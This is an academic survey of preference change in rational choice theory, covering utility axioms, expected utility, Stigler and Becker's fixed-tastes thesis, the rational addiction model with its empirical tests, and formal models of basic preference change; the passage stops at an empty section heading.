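# Preference change, weakness of will and second-order preferences in rational choice theory

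## What does utility maximisation assume about preferences?

Economists, political scientists and philosophers use rational choice theory to explain decisions and to give advice about them. In the theory, a person ranks her options consistently and chooses the one she ranks highest. Economists mostly use this model to predict what consumers, voters and firms will do. Philosophers more often treat it as a standard that a reasonable person ought to meet.

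Real people are hard to fit into the theory of utility maximisation. Their tastes change as they grow older. They resolve to give something up and then don't, and some of them would rather not have the desires they act on. Whether the theory can describe such people, or be useful to them, depends first on how it defines a preference.

### Rankings and numbers

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. Wanting coffee more than tea is a preference, but simply wanting coffee is not. A person strictly prefers coffee to tea if she ranks coffee higher, is indifferent if she ranks the two level, and weakly prefers coffee to tea if she ranks coffee at least as high.

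Such attitudes form an ordering if they meet two conditions, or axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, she weakly prefers one to the other. *Transitivity* requires that if she weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, then she weakly prefers A to C.

Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of one particular friend. She is not indifferent, because indifference would be a judgement and she has made none. Most decision theorists therefore require only that she be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

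The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that her earlier trades don't affect her willingness to pay, but a collector who notices the pattern might refuse to continue. Donald Davidson defended transitivity by comparing preference to length. If someone reported that one stick was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would doubt that he was measuring length. Davidson thought we should likewise doubt that a cyclical ranking expresses preferences.

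Together, the two axioms give us a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that a more preferred option always gets a higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can score each city by counting the cities on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Cardiff then gets 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 100, 7 and 0, would work equally well.

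If she also ranked Amsterdam above Cardiff, no numbers would work, because Amsterdam's number would have to be larger than itself. Numbers would also fail to represent her ranking if she had not compared two of the options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which would imply a comparison she has not made. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

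A person maximises utility when she chooses the option she ranks highest. Utility in this sense is not pleasure or any other good she pursues, so an ascetic who ranks pain above comfort can maximise it as well as anyone. Earlier economists did use the word to mean pleasure, but early in the twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that economists should make do with rankings.

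### Expected utility

A ranking alone does not show how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developing an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used lotteries to measure such differences. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she is indifferent. If this happens when the lottery gives her a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we could instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, which would put Bangkok at 4.

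The method needs two further axioms. *Continuity* requires that if she ranks one option between two others, some lottery between the outer two is exactly as good to her as the middle one. *Independence* requires that if she weakly prefers B to A, she also weakly prefers any lottery with B as a prize to the same lottery with A in B's place. Someone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

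Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives an everyday decision of this sort. You have an appointment. If you walk, you will be a little late. The bus will get you there early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. With some utilities filled in for illustration, the problem looks like this:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | early (10) | very late (0) |
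| Walk | a little late (6) | a little late (6) |

If the probability of light traffic is 0.7, the bus has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for walking, so you should take the bus. If the probability is below 0.6, you should walk.

Independence is the most contested of the four axioms. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais pointed out that people who seem sensible violate it. In one version of his case, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by Independence their preference should not have switched.

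### Savage and Jeffrey

The bus table has the structure that Leonard Savage gave to decision theory in 1954. Its columns are *states* of the world, which the person cannot control. Its rows are *acts*, and its cells hold the *consequence* of each act in each state. Beliefs concern states, desires concern consequences, and preferences among acts follow from the two together. This separates belief from desire, but it leaves no place for preferences among states, such as a hope for light traffic.

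Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, drops the division. Everything a person believes or desires is a proposition, including the propositions that describe her own acts. The desirability of a proposition *p* is an average over the different ways *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on in which it could be true:

Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*p*ᵢ) × P(*p*ᵢ | *p*)

The formula again gives 7 for "I take the bus", and it also applies to "traffic is light". Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will take the bus, whatever the traffic. Then light traffic has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 and heavy traffic has a desirability of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, so you prefer light traffic.

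The difference matters when people evaluate their own preferences. In Jeffrey's framework, "I prefer smoking to not smoking" is a proposition like any other, so a smoker can wish it were false just as she can wish for light traffic. In Savage's framework, her future tastes would most naturally be treated as states, to which she assigns probabilities but no value. A modeller could instead include the tastes in the consequences ("goes without a cigarette and craves one"). But Savage requires her to rank every possible act, meaning every assignment of consequences to states, and some of these acts would give her that consequence in a state where she has no craving.

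Jeffrey's flexibility also has a drawback. Savage distinguishes the utility of a consequence from the expected utility of an act, whereas Jeffrey uses a single measure for everything, and that measure does not distinguish a person's basic preferences from the rest.

### Patterns in choice or states of mind

None of this settles what makes it true that a person prefers coffee to tea. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists work from choices alone, without appealing to mental states. On the *revealed preference* reading that grew out of his proposal, preferring coffee to tea is nothing more than choosing coffee in certain circumstances where tea is available. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this claim from two others often made alongside it: that choices are the only evidence economists should consider, and that economists can usefully compute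 utility functions from records of choices. An economist can compute utility functions this way without believing that a preference is only a pattern of choices.

On the rival reading, a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this reading in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* by comparing mental states to electrons, which physicists take to be real although nobody observes them directly. For the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, covering everything the person finds relevant to her choice. Bradley also treats preferences as judgements, which explain choices but are distinct from them.

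Beck sets out two standard objections to the revealed preference reading. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, and anyone who infers that she likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. The second is that if preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the first objection. She accepts that economists must take account of a person's beliefs when they describe her options, so that Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream, but holds that the preference itself can still consist in behaviour.

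The dispute matters a good deal for weakness of will, though it may hardly matter for forecasting coffee sales. If a person's choices determine what she prefers, she cannot choose against her own preference, and a smoker's wish to be free of her craving counts only to the extent that it shows in her actions. Weakness of will is easier to describe if preferences are mental states, but Hausman's version of this view helps less than one might expect. He treats a preference as an evaluation that already includes every consideration that moves a person, and she can hardly act against such an evaluation. To describe someone who does what she thinks is worse, we need a judgement about what is best that can fail to move her.

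### Derived and fundamental preferences

In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli ask the reader to choose between two lottery tickets, one in each hand. You are indifferent until you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and then you prefer it. In one sense your preferences have changed, but you wanted a winning ticket all along. Your preference for the left-hand ticket is *derived*, meaning that you hold it because of a more basic preference and a belief, and it can change when the belief does. A *fundamental* preference does not rest on any other preference together with beliefs.

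Standard theory easily handles derived preference change. If the radio reports an accident on the bus route and your probability of light traffic drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the expected utility of the bus falls to 5 and you walk. Every utility in the table stays the same. If you came to enjoy walking for its own sake, so that its utility rose from 6 to 8, you would also walk, but news about traffic would not explain that change.

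Information can also change fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. The letter causes the change, but she doesn't learn from it that parties are a poor means to something else she wants, as she would if the change were in a derived preference.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences are fundamental, meaning that they do not rest on other preferences. If every preference rested on another, the chain would have to go on for ever or return to where it began. A finite mind cannot hold an infinite chain, and a circle of preferences seems to justify nothing. Someone who thinks that attitudes can support one another will dispute the claim about circles. Separately, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's basic tastes do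 not change.

### Preferences over time

The axioms don't refer to time. Suppose a shopper ranks three mustards A, B, C this month and C, A, B the next. Both rankings are complete and transitive, so she has broken no rule. The axioms do constrain her new ranking. If she now ranks C above A and still ranks A above B, she must rank C above B. But the axioms don't determine whether she should keep A above B, or whether she had good reason to stop ranking A first. Bradley says explicitly that principles of rationality require only consistency and do not determine what anyone should value.

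In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, the philosopher Spohn describes what he calls a local decision model, which consists of an agent at a certain time and her options, probabilities and utilities. It cannot represent a change of preference. To represent one, theorists draw a tree of successive choices and attach a separate local model to each point where someone has to choose. In effect, they treat the person as a series of *time slices*, each a decision maker with her own preferences.

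Any link between the slices has to come from a further assumption. The usual one is *dynamic consistency*, which says that at each later point the person still wants to carry out her earlier plan, if she has learned nothing relevant in the meantime. The bus passenger who changes her mind after the traffic report satisfies this assumption, but Homer's Ulysses does not. Before he reaches the sirens, he would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. So he has the crew tie him to the mast, and he gets home after some humiliation. The change in his ranking violates dynamic consistency, even if his rankings before and during the song are each flawless.

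The economist Peter Hammond tried to connect dynamic consistency with the axioms. He considered people who plan by working backwards from the choices they expect to make later. He showed that they can always count on following the path that looks best at the start only if they maximise expected utility and change their minds only by learning in accordance with the rules of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reject the backward planning and others reject Hammond's notion of dynamic consistency. Either way, dynamic consistency needs its own defence, because a person could satisfy the axioms every day and still never carry out a plan.

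### Four phenomena

It helps to keep apart four things that people tend to run together when they talk about changing their minds or giving in.

A *lasting change of taste* is the simplest kind of preference change. For example, a man who loved rich meat at twenty may hate it at sixty. One preference ranking has replaced another, and he is not in conflict with himself at either age.

In a *temporary reversal*, the ranking switches as time passes or a temptation comes near, and may well switch back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50, but one apple today to two tomorrow. If she keeps this pattern of preferences, on the fiftieth day she will take the single apple, against her earlier plan. The next time the apples are weeks away, she will again prefer to wait.

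*Akrasia* is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment at the time of action. For example, a guest at a party pours himself another drink while thinking that he would do better to stop. In everyday use, "weakness of will" covers both akrasia and giving up a resolution too easily, even if one now thinks that doing so is best.

People can also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but would prefer not to have that preference. She is not necessarily weak-willed, since she may think that smoking this cigarette is sensible given her craving.

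From the outside, the woman with the apple and the guest with the drink look much alike, and critics of impatience often attribute it to weakness of will. But she ranks the apple first when she takes it, whereas the guest takes the drink without ranking it first. A modeller can give the man who went off meat one utility function for his youth and another for his old age, and can treat the woman similarly, but only by giving up dynamic consistency. The guest is harder to model because no single ranking fits both his judgment and his act, so the modeller has to choose which one to represent. For the smoker, a utility function over smoking and abstaining accurately ranks those two options, but it leaves out her wish to be rid of the craving, which is not among the options.

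## Can changing behaviour be explained by fixed tastes?

The man who went off rich meat as he grew older may have the same basic tastes as before, although they seem to have changed. Perhaps he still wants a good meal followed by a quiet night, but his digestion has got worse and rich meat no longer gives him both.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists look for this kind of explanation whenever behaviour changes. Their title is a Latin saying meaning "there is no arguing about tastes". People usually take it to mean that once a disagreement comes down to taste, there is nothing left to discuss. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as saying that we don't argue about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

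Stigler and Becker's argument is mainly about method. An economist who attributes a fall in hat sales to a declining taste for hats has nothing more to investigate. If she assumes that tastes have stayed the same, she has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include time, skill and information. Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their thesis directly. They defended it as the more productive assumption and applied it to behaviour that seems to refute it.

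### Music, heroin and fashion

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what the theory calls *commodities*, such as the appreciation of music. Their tastes are for these commodities, and they want most goods only as a means of producing them. A commodity has no market price, but it has a *shadow price*, which is what it costs the person to produce one more unit. Shadow prices can change even when shop prices stay the same.

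The economist Alfred Marshall observed that hearing good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds a skill, which they call *consumption capital*. Suppose an hour is worth $30 to a listener, and she gets one unit of appreciation from it as a novice and three once she has experience. Practice has cut her price per unit from $30 to $10, so she consumes more appreciation, as she would of anything that became cheaper. Her listening time may rise or fall. If she used to listen for one hour to get one unit, she will now listen for two hours if she wants six units, but only forty minutes if she wants two.

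With heroin the effect is reversed. The commodity is "euphoria", and past euphoria makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a dose at first yields ten units and later only five. Each unit now costs twice as much, so the user cuts back, say to eight units. But eight units now take 1.6 doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although he values euphoria exactly as he did before.

The result depends on his demand for euphoria being *inelastic*, meaning that he cuts back proportionately less than the price rises. Had he cut back to four units, 0.8 of a dose would have been enough. Stigler and Becker therefore argue that heroin is addictive because the demand for euphoria is inelastic, which reverses the usual account that users ignore the price of heroin because they are addicted. They call the addiction harmful only in the sense that it uses up consumption capital. They think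 that stopping a user who correctly foresaw the consequences would make him worse off.

Fashion looks like the hardest case for fixed tastes, since people stop wanting clothes that are as warm and well made as ever. According to Stigler and Becker, people want fashionable clothes for social distinction, by which they mean showing that one is quick to recognise what others will soon approve of. A coat stops providing distinction once everyone has one like it. Distinction is also scarce, so when some people gain it by adopting a new style, others lose it and have to spend more to keep up, which would explain why people feel forced to follow fashions. On this account, we should find fashions in things that others can see and that wear out fairly soon, so there should be more fashion in clothes than in car pistons, and more in furniture than in houses.

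They explain resistance to change in a similar way. When a country modernises, the old usually change their habits less than the young. An old person has already invested in skills that suit the old way of life, and has fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones, so she might behave differently from her granddaughter even if they had identical tastes. Observers instead conclude that the old are more attached to tradition.

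### The rational addiction model

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the account of heroin into a general model. A person's utility at any moment is *u*(*c*, *S*), where *c* is her current consumption of the addictive good and *S* is a stock that sums up her past consumption. (Utility also depends on everything else she buys, which we can leave aside.) The stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ:

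change in *S* = *c* − δ*S*

If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers her utility, for example by damaging her health. It may also raise the *marginal utility* of consumption, the extra utility from consuming a little more. A heavy smoker may feel worse overall than a light smoker but still get more out of the next cigarette. The function *u* assigns the same value to the same combination of *c* and *S* throughout her life, and only the stock varies.

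She then chooses a plan for her whole life that maximises total utility, discounting the future at a rate σ. For her, the full price of a cigarette includes the shop price and the money value of the future harm it will do.

Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead her to consume more later. A larger stock has two opposing effects on her later consumption. It raises the marginal utility of smoking, but it also raises the full price, because further damage is worse for someone who has already done herself a lot of damage. The effect on marginal utility is the stronger one when

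(σ + 2δ) × α_cs > −α_ss

Here α_cs measures how much the stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and −α_ss measures how quickly the harm from an extra unit of stock increases as the stock grows. Becker and Murphy call this condition *adjacent complementarity*.

The condition implies that impatient people are more prone to addiction. Suppose α_cs and −α_ss both equal 1 and δ is 0.4. If someone discounts the future at 5% a year, the left-hand side is 0.85 and she is not potentially addicted. At 30% a year, it is 1.1 and she is potentially addicted. In this model, a person is rational if she plans consistently, even if she cares very little about her future.

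Whether potential addiction escalates depends on how steeply consumption rises with the stock. Suppose half the stock fades each year and a smoker's best plan is to consume 0.7 × *S* − 2. The table shows roughly what happens to her from three starting points.

| Stock now | Consumed this year | Fades this year | Stock next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
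| 11 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 11.2 |

At a stock of 10 her smoking stays constant, but the balance is unstable. With a stock of 11, her stock and her smoking both keep growing, and with a stock of 9, both shrink until she quits. If the relation between the two is flatter at high stocks, the growth eventually stops at a high level of smoking. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little.

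It also lets a temporary event have permanent effects. A soldier who takes drugs to cope with the stress of a war may come home with a stock of 11 where he would otherwise have had 9. The stress is over, but continuing to take drugs is now in his interest, as the model defines it. Becker and Murphy have Vietnam veterans in mind, though they note that most of the addicted ones stopped after returning to the United States.

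The model explains abrupt quitting, or going "cold turkey", in much the same way. When past and present use reinforce each other strongly enough, the best level of consumption jumps at a critical stock. Just above it, the best plan is to use heavily for years, and that later use makes heavy use worthwhile now. Heavy use now is no longer worthwhile just below it, because the best plan there is to be free of the drug soon. A small rise in price can therefore take someone from heavy use to none. Quitting hurts, but she accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy conclude that we don't need weakness of will to explain why strong addictions end suddenly.

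They are less convincing about people who fail to quit. They compare a smoker who says she wants to stop but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. In their view, neither has yet found a way to do it whose benefits outweigh the costs. This may be true of many smokers, who try gum and then a clinic before something works. But it leaves out the smoker who thinks stopping today would be worth it and lights up anyway.

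### Do smokers look ahead?

Economists already had models of habit in which past smoking raises present smoking. The theory of rational addiction adds foresight. If a smoker expects cigarettes to cost more next year, she expects to smoke less then, so keeping up the habit is worth less to her and she should cut down now. A person who forms habits without looking ahead would not cut down until the price rose.

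Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this effect in cigarette sales and prices in US states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated how each year's sales depended on the current price and on sales in the years before and after. Smoking this year also affects smoking next year, so a simple correlation would not have shown the direction of influence. They therefore used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the variation in sales that came from prices. Higher future consumption went with higher present consumption, as the theory implies. They also found that a lasting price change had almost twice as large an effect in the long run as in the short run, which is consistent with a stock that takes time to adjust.

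Several later studies of cigarettes and other substances reached similar results. But Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that the evidence was fragile. When they repeated the analysis with data up to 1997, they found much the same pattern, and next year's consumption had about a third of the effect of last year's. They then allowed each state to have its own long-term trend, and the effect of future prices almost disappeared. One possible reason is that tobacco companies or state governments raise prices where smoking is already declining. Future prices would then be correlated with present smoking even if smokers did not take them into account.

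It was also unclear how smokers could have known next year's prices. Legislatures enacted only eight of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance. Gruber and Koszegi therefore looked at the months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. Sales were a poor measure of smoking in those months because people stock up. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax went from 10 to 35 cents a pack. They then fell to about 6 packs.

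To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Koszegi used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which report whether the mother smoked and how much. The United States has about four million births a year, enough to estimate smoking in each state month by month. Women smoked less after a tax increase became law but before it took effect. The effect was about four-fifths as large when they allowed for separate state trends. New mothers are not typical smokers, but this is much better evidence of foresight than the annual sales figures.

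Auld and Grootendorst (2004) found another problem with the annual method when they applied it to ordinary groceries in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. The method classified milk, eggs and oranges as rationally addictive. If people buy nearly the same amount of milk every year, next year's sales help predict this year's whether or not anyone is planning ahead. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that such false positives were likely for any good whose consumption changes slowly, and also when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand.

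Economists have since proposed estimating an equation that describes the path a rational addict would follow, with consumption depending directly on only one earlier period. With this method, milk drinking looks habitual but not forward-looking, while cigarette smoking still fits the rational addiction model. So the earlier result for milk discredits the usual test of the theory more than the theory itself.

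Even good evidence that smokers look ahead doesn't show that their preferences are consistent over time. Gruber and Koszegi changed one assumption in Becker and Murphy's model by adding present bias, extra weight on whatever comes immediately. Their smoker looks ahead and responds to announced taxes, but she plans to quit next year and changes her mind when next year comes. The two models predict such similar responses to prices that Gruber and Koszegi could not tell them apart with their data.

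Gruber and Koszegi think other evidence favours the present-biased version. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Some people trying to give up also punish themselves for smoking. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their daily limit. Someone who trusts herself to follow her own plan has no reason to make smoking more unpleasant. Failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence, because a consistent person might be experimenting to find out how hard it is. Still, over half of serious attempts fail within a week, and Gruber and Koszegi doubt that smokers could learn so slowly.

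If smokers carry out their own plans, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to others. If they are present-biased, it should also take account of the harm they do to themselves against their own earlier wishes. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that counting this harm would add at least a dollar a pack to the best tax.

### Describing the options more finely

Stigler and Becker's method is an example of a more general strategy. When someone switches from A to B, the modeller describes the options in more detail until the person turns out to have had one ranking of them all along. Suppose a man switches from meat to fish because meat has started to give him indigestion. On this approach, he has always preferred meat without indigestion to fish, and fish to meat with indigestion.

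A modeller can always explain changing behaviour by fixed tastes if she describes the options finely enough. If she writes the date into each option, so that "meat at twenty" and "meat at sixty" are different things, a single ranking will fit whatever a man eats over his life. Dates alone will not explain every reversal, because a woman who plans to wait for two apples and then takes one is choosing between the same dated apples both times. The modeller can cover this case by also including the day of the choice in each option. But then everyone's tastes count as fixed whatever they do, and the claim that they are fixed gives us no idea what anyone will do next.

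Even a more restrained modeller has to assume that something other than the person's tastes changed. Bradley, in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), objects that such assumptions may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The account of heroin assumes a stock of "euphoric capital", which nobody can observe directly, and an inelastic demand for euphoria. It may be simpler to suppose that a drug that acts on the brain can change a person's basic wants.

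Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, criticise a version of the strategy that treats every apparent change of taste as a response to information. On this version, a meal is a gamble over many finely described outcomes, and the diner changes his mind as he learns how likely each one is. This requires him to have given some probability to every relevant outcome in advance, so he could never discover one that had not occurred to him. It is also hard to see how he could switch back and forth, because learning rules possibilities out and does not bring them back.

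Their other example is a man fighting alcoholism who avoids a bar because he expects that seeing wine would reverse his preference against drinking. If his ranking were fixed and he changed his mind only by learning, he would have no reversal to fear. Dietrich and List add that someone with beliefs and preferences about so many detailed outcomes would be implausibly complex, so simplifying the theory of his tastes this way requires a more complicated theory of his mind.

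Some of these objections apply less to consumption capital than to learning. A stock can fall as well as rise, so a person can go back to her old behaviour. Becker and Murphy construct a rational cycle of overeating and dieting from two stocks: an appetite that eating builds up quickly, and a body weight that changes slowly and discourages eating. The complaint about complexity has force if preferences are states of mind, but an economist who regards them as patterns in choice will not mind if the diner has no such list of outcomes in his head. The man outside the bar is a problem for both versions, because Becker and Murphy's addict never expects to disagree with her own plan.

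Defenders of fixed tastes have a good reply to the charge of being ad hoc. A modeller who may change people's tastes whenever she likes can also fit any behaviour. Stigler and Becker complained that economists used changes of taste as "a convenient crutch" when their analysis had broken down. Dietrich and List accept that a theory of changing preferences needs restrictions too, and they describe what one would have to specify in their theory before anyone could refute it.

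The difference between the two approaches is also less clear than it seems. A critic could say that the smoker's taste for cigarettes grows as she smokes, while Becker and Murphy could say that her stock grows and her tastes stay the same. Both could use the same utility function *u*(*c*, *S*). Becker and Murphy insist that the difference is more than verbal, because in their model present and future behaviour belong to one consistent plan. That is a real difference, but it comes from the assumption that the smoker foresees her future and plans consistently for it. A completely short-sighted smoker could have the same utility function and would ignore next year's tax.

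A redescription has testable content when it rules out some possible behaviour. The modeller must therefore decide which features of the options matter, and how any hidden quantity grows and decays, before she sees the choices she wants to explain. Before the 1977 paper appeared, the editor of the *American Economic Review* told Stigler and Becker that their sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to produce any refutable hypotheses. This was a little unfair to the section on fashion, which a craze for stylish pistons would contradict. For addiction, Becker and Murphy later specified how the hidden stock changes and derived an effect of future prices that researchers could test.

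Such tests apply to particular models, and any one of those models can fail without refuting the assumption that tastes are fixed. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmful addictive good to have relatively little effect on how much addicts use. Becker and Murphy concluded that, in the long run, demand for addictive goods tends to respond more to price than demand for other goods does. Both models keep tastes fixed, so an economist who found that heavy smokers barely react to a permanent tax could reject Becker and Murphy's model and return to Stigler and Becker's.

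## How can a theory describe a change in basic preferences?

A theory in which basic tastes change has to restrict which changes can happen. Otherwise it is open to Stigler and Becker's complaint that a change of taste can explain anything. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics, but economists have modelled some kinds of it since the 1970s, and philosophers later worked out others.

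### When a new property starts to matter

A man who loves rich food develops gallstones and starts to eat plainly. He always knew burgers were unhealthy, but he didn't use to care.

Dietrich and List explain a change like this as a change in the man's *motivational state*, the set of properties that influence his preferences at a given time. His *weighing relation*, which ranks bundles of properties, never changes. To find out which of two meals he prefers, we take the properties of each meal that currently motivate him and see which bundle the weighing relation ranks higher.

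Suppose a burger is tasty but not healthy, boiled cabbage is healthy but not tasty, and a stale sandwich is neither. Suppose also that his weighing relation puts "tasty and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "tasty", and last having neither property. His ranking of the meals then depends on what motivates him:

| What motivates him | His ranking of the meals |
|---|---|
| Taste | burger first, cabbage and sandwich level |
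| Taste and health | cabbage, then burger, then sandwich |
| Health | cabbage first, burger and sandwich level |
| Neither | all three level |

Before his illness, only taste motivates him, so he orders the burger. Once health also motivates him, he orders the cabbage. He hasn't learned anything about either meal, and his weighing relation ranked "healthy" above "tasty" all along.

Dietrich and List restrict changes in basic preferences with two principles. First, a person is indifferent between two options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property starts to motivate him but neither of two options has it, his ranking of those two stays the same. For example, if he prefers a burger to a sandwich and neither is healthy, he will still prefer the burger when health starts to matter to him. Dietrich and List prove that the two principles hold exactly when a single weighing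 relation generates all his rankings. The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible for him, so is the state containing only the properties they share.

They leave it to psychologists to explain why a property starts to motivate someone. The person might notice it, respond to it emotionally, or understand it for the first time. A modeller can also assume that some properties crowd out others. For example, the social researcher Richard Titmuss suggested that paying blood donors makes them lose sight of the good they do.

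The weighing relation looks much like the fixed ranking that Stigler and Becker wanted. Dietrich and List accept that one can read it this way. On that reading, the man has permanent preferences over meals as he perceives them, and his illness changes what he perceives. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that the preferences that change in this model are not fundamental, because they rest on the weighing relation.

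That seems right, but it doesn't help Stigler and Becker much. A fixed weighing relation still allows a person's preferences to reverse when his surroundings change, as in Dietrich and List's case of the man who avoids the bar.

The weighing relation might also change, and Dietrich and List have no account of how. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student for whom a lot of mathematics always counts against a course. In Dietrich and List's model, she could stop minding mathematics if it dropped out of her motivational state, but she could never come to love it. People sometimes come to love what they used to avoid, so the model probably covers only one kind of preference change.

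### Carrying a change through to other preferences

Bradley's model uses Jeffrey's framework, where the usual rule for learning is *conditioning*. Suppose you prefer to bring white wine if your hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. When you learn that they are serving fish, you adopt the preference you already had for that case. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) generalises the rule to cases where the person doesn't become certain of anything and her desires may change as well as her beliefs.

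The modeller divides the possibilities into cells *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Some experience then changes the person's attitudes to the cells. Let *p* and *v* be her old degrees of belief and desirabilities, and *q* and *w* her new ones. Under *generalised conditioning*, her new attitudes to any proposition *X* are

*q*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*X* | *A*ᵢ) × *q*(*A*ᵢ)

*w*(*X*) = Σ [*v*(*X* and *A*ᵢ) + *w*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] × *q*(*A*ᵢ | *X*)

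The first equation keeps her old belief in *X* given each cell and weights it by the cell's new probability. The second raises or lowers the desirability of each way *X* could be true by the same amount as the desirability of its cell has changed, then takes the average.

Suppose the outgoing person who lost her taste for company after learning of a death from a letter is a student, and her university will give her either a room in a shared house or a studio flat, with equal probability. The cells are a year in company and a year alone, which she also thinks equally likely. She has a three-quarters chance of company in the house and a one-quarter chance in the flat. The house is cheaper, which is worth 4 points to her in either kind of year. Before the letter, a year in company has a desirability of 30 and a year alone has 10. After the letter, these two values are swapped, but her beliefs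 are unchanged.

| | In company | Alone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, before the letter | 31 | 13 | 26.5 |
| Flat, before the letter | 27 | 9 | 13.5 |
| House, after the letter | 11 | 33 | 16.5 |
| Flat, after the letter | 7 | 29 | 23.5 |

Every number in the "company" column falls by 20 and every number in the "alone" column rises by 20. The house's new overall desirability is 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 33 = 16.5. She used to hope for the house and now hopes for the flat, although she would still prefer the cheaper house if she knew which kind of year she would have.

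The first equation gives a different result only when beliefs change. If she came to think the probability of company was just 0.2, her probability of getting the house would fall from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

This model holds fixed the person's preferences on the supposition that a given cell is true. Bradley shows that if these stay fixed and her preferences satisfy Jeffrey's other axioms, she must revise her attitudes by the two equations. He doesn't claim that they always do stay fixed. For example, someone who learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it may form new attitudes that have little to do with the information.

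In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley compares this model with two stricter ones. Classical conditioning explains every change of preference as a result of new information. Jeffrey's own version also lets a person's prior beliefs change. Only generalised conditioning lets her fundamental desires change too.

However, the model may be too permissive. Grüne-Yanoff (2011) points out in *Preference change and conservatism* that any change will fit the equations if the modeller chooses suitable cells. Suppose the letter made the student prefer the flat even supposing that she would have company. The equations rule this out if we use two cells. But we could instead use four, one for each combination of housing and company, and give each combination any new desirability we liked.

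### Changing as little as possible

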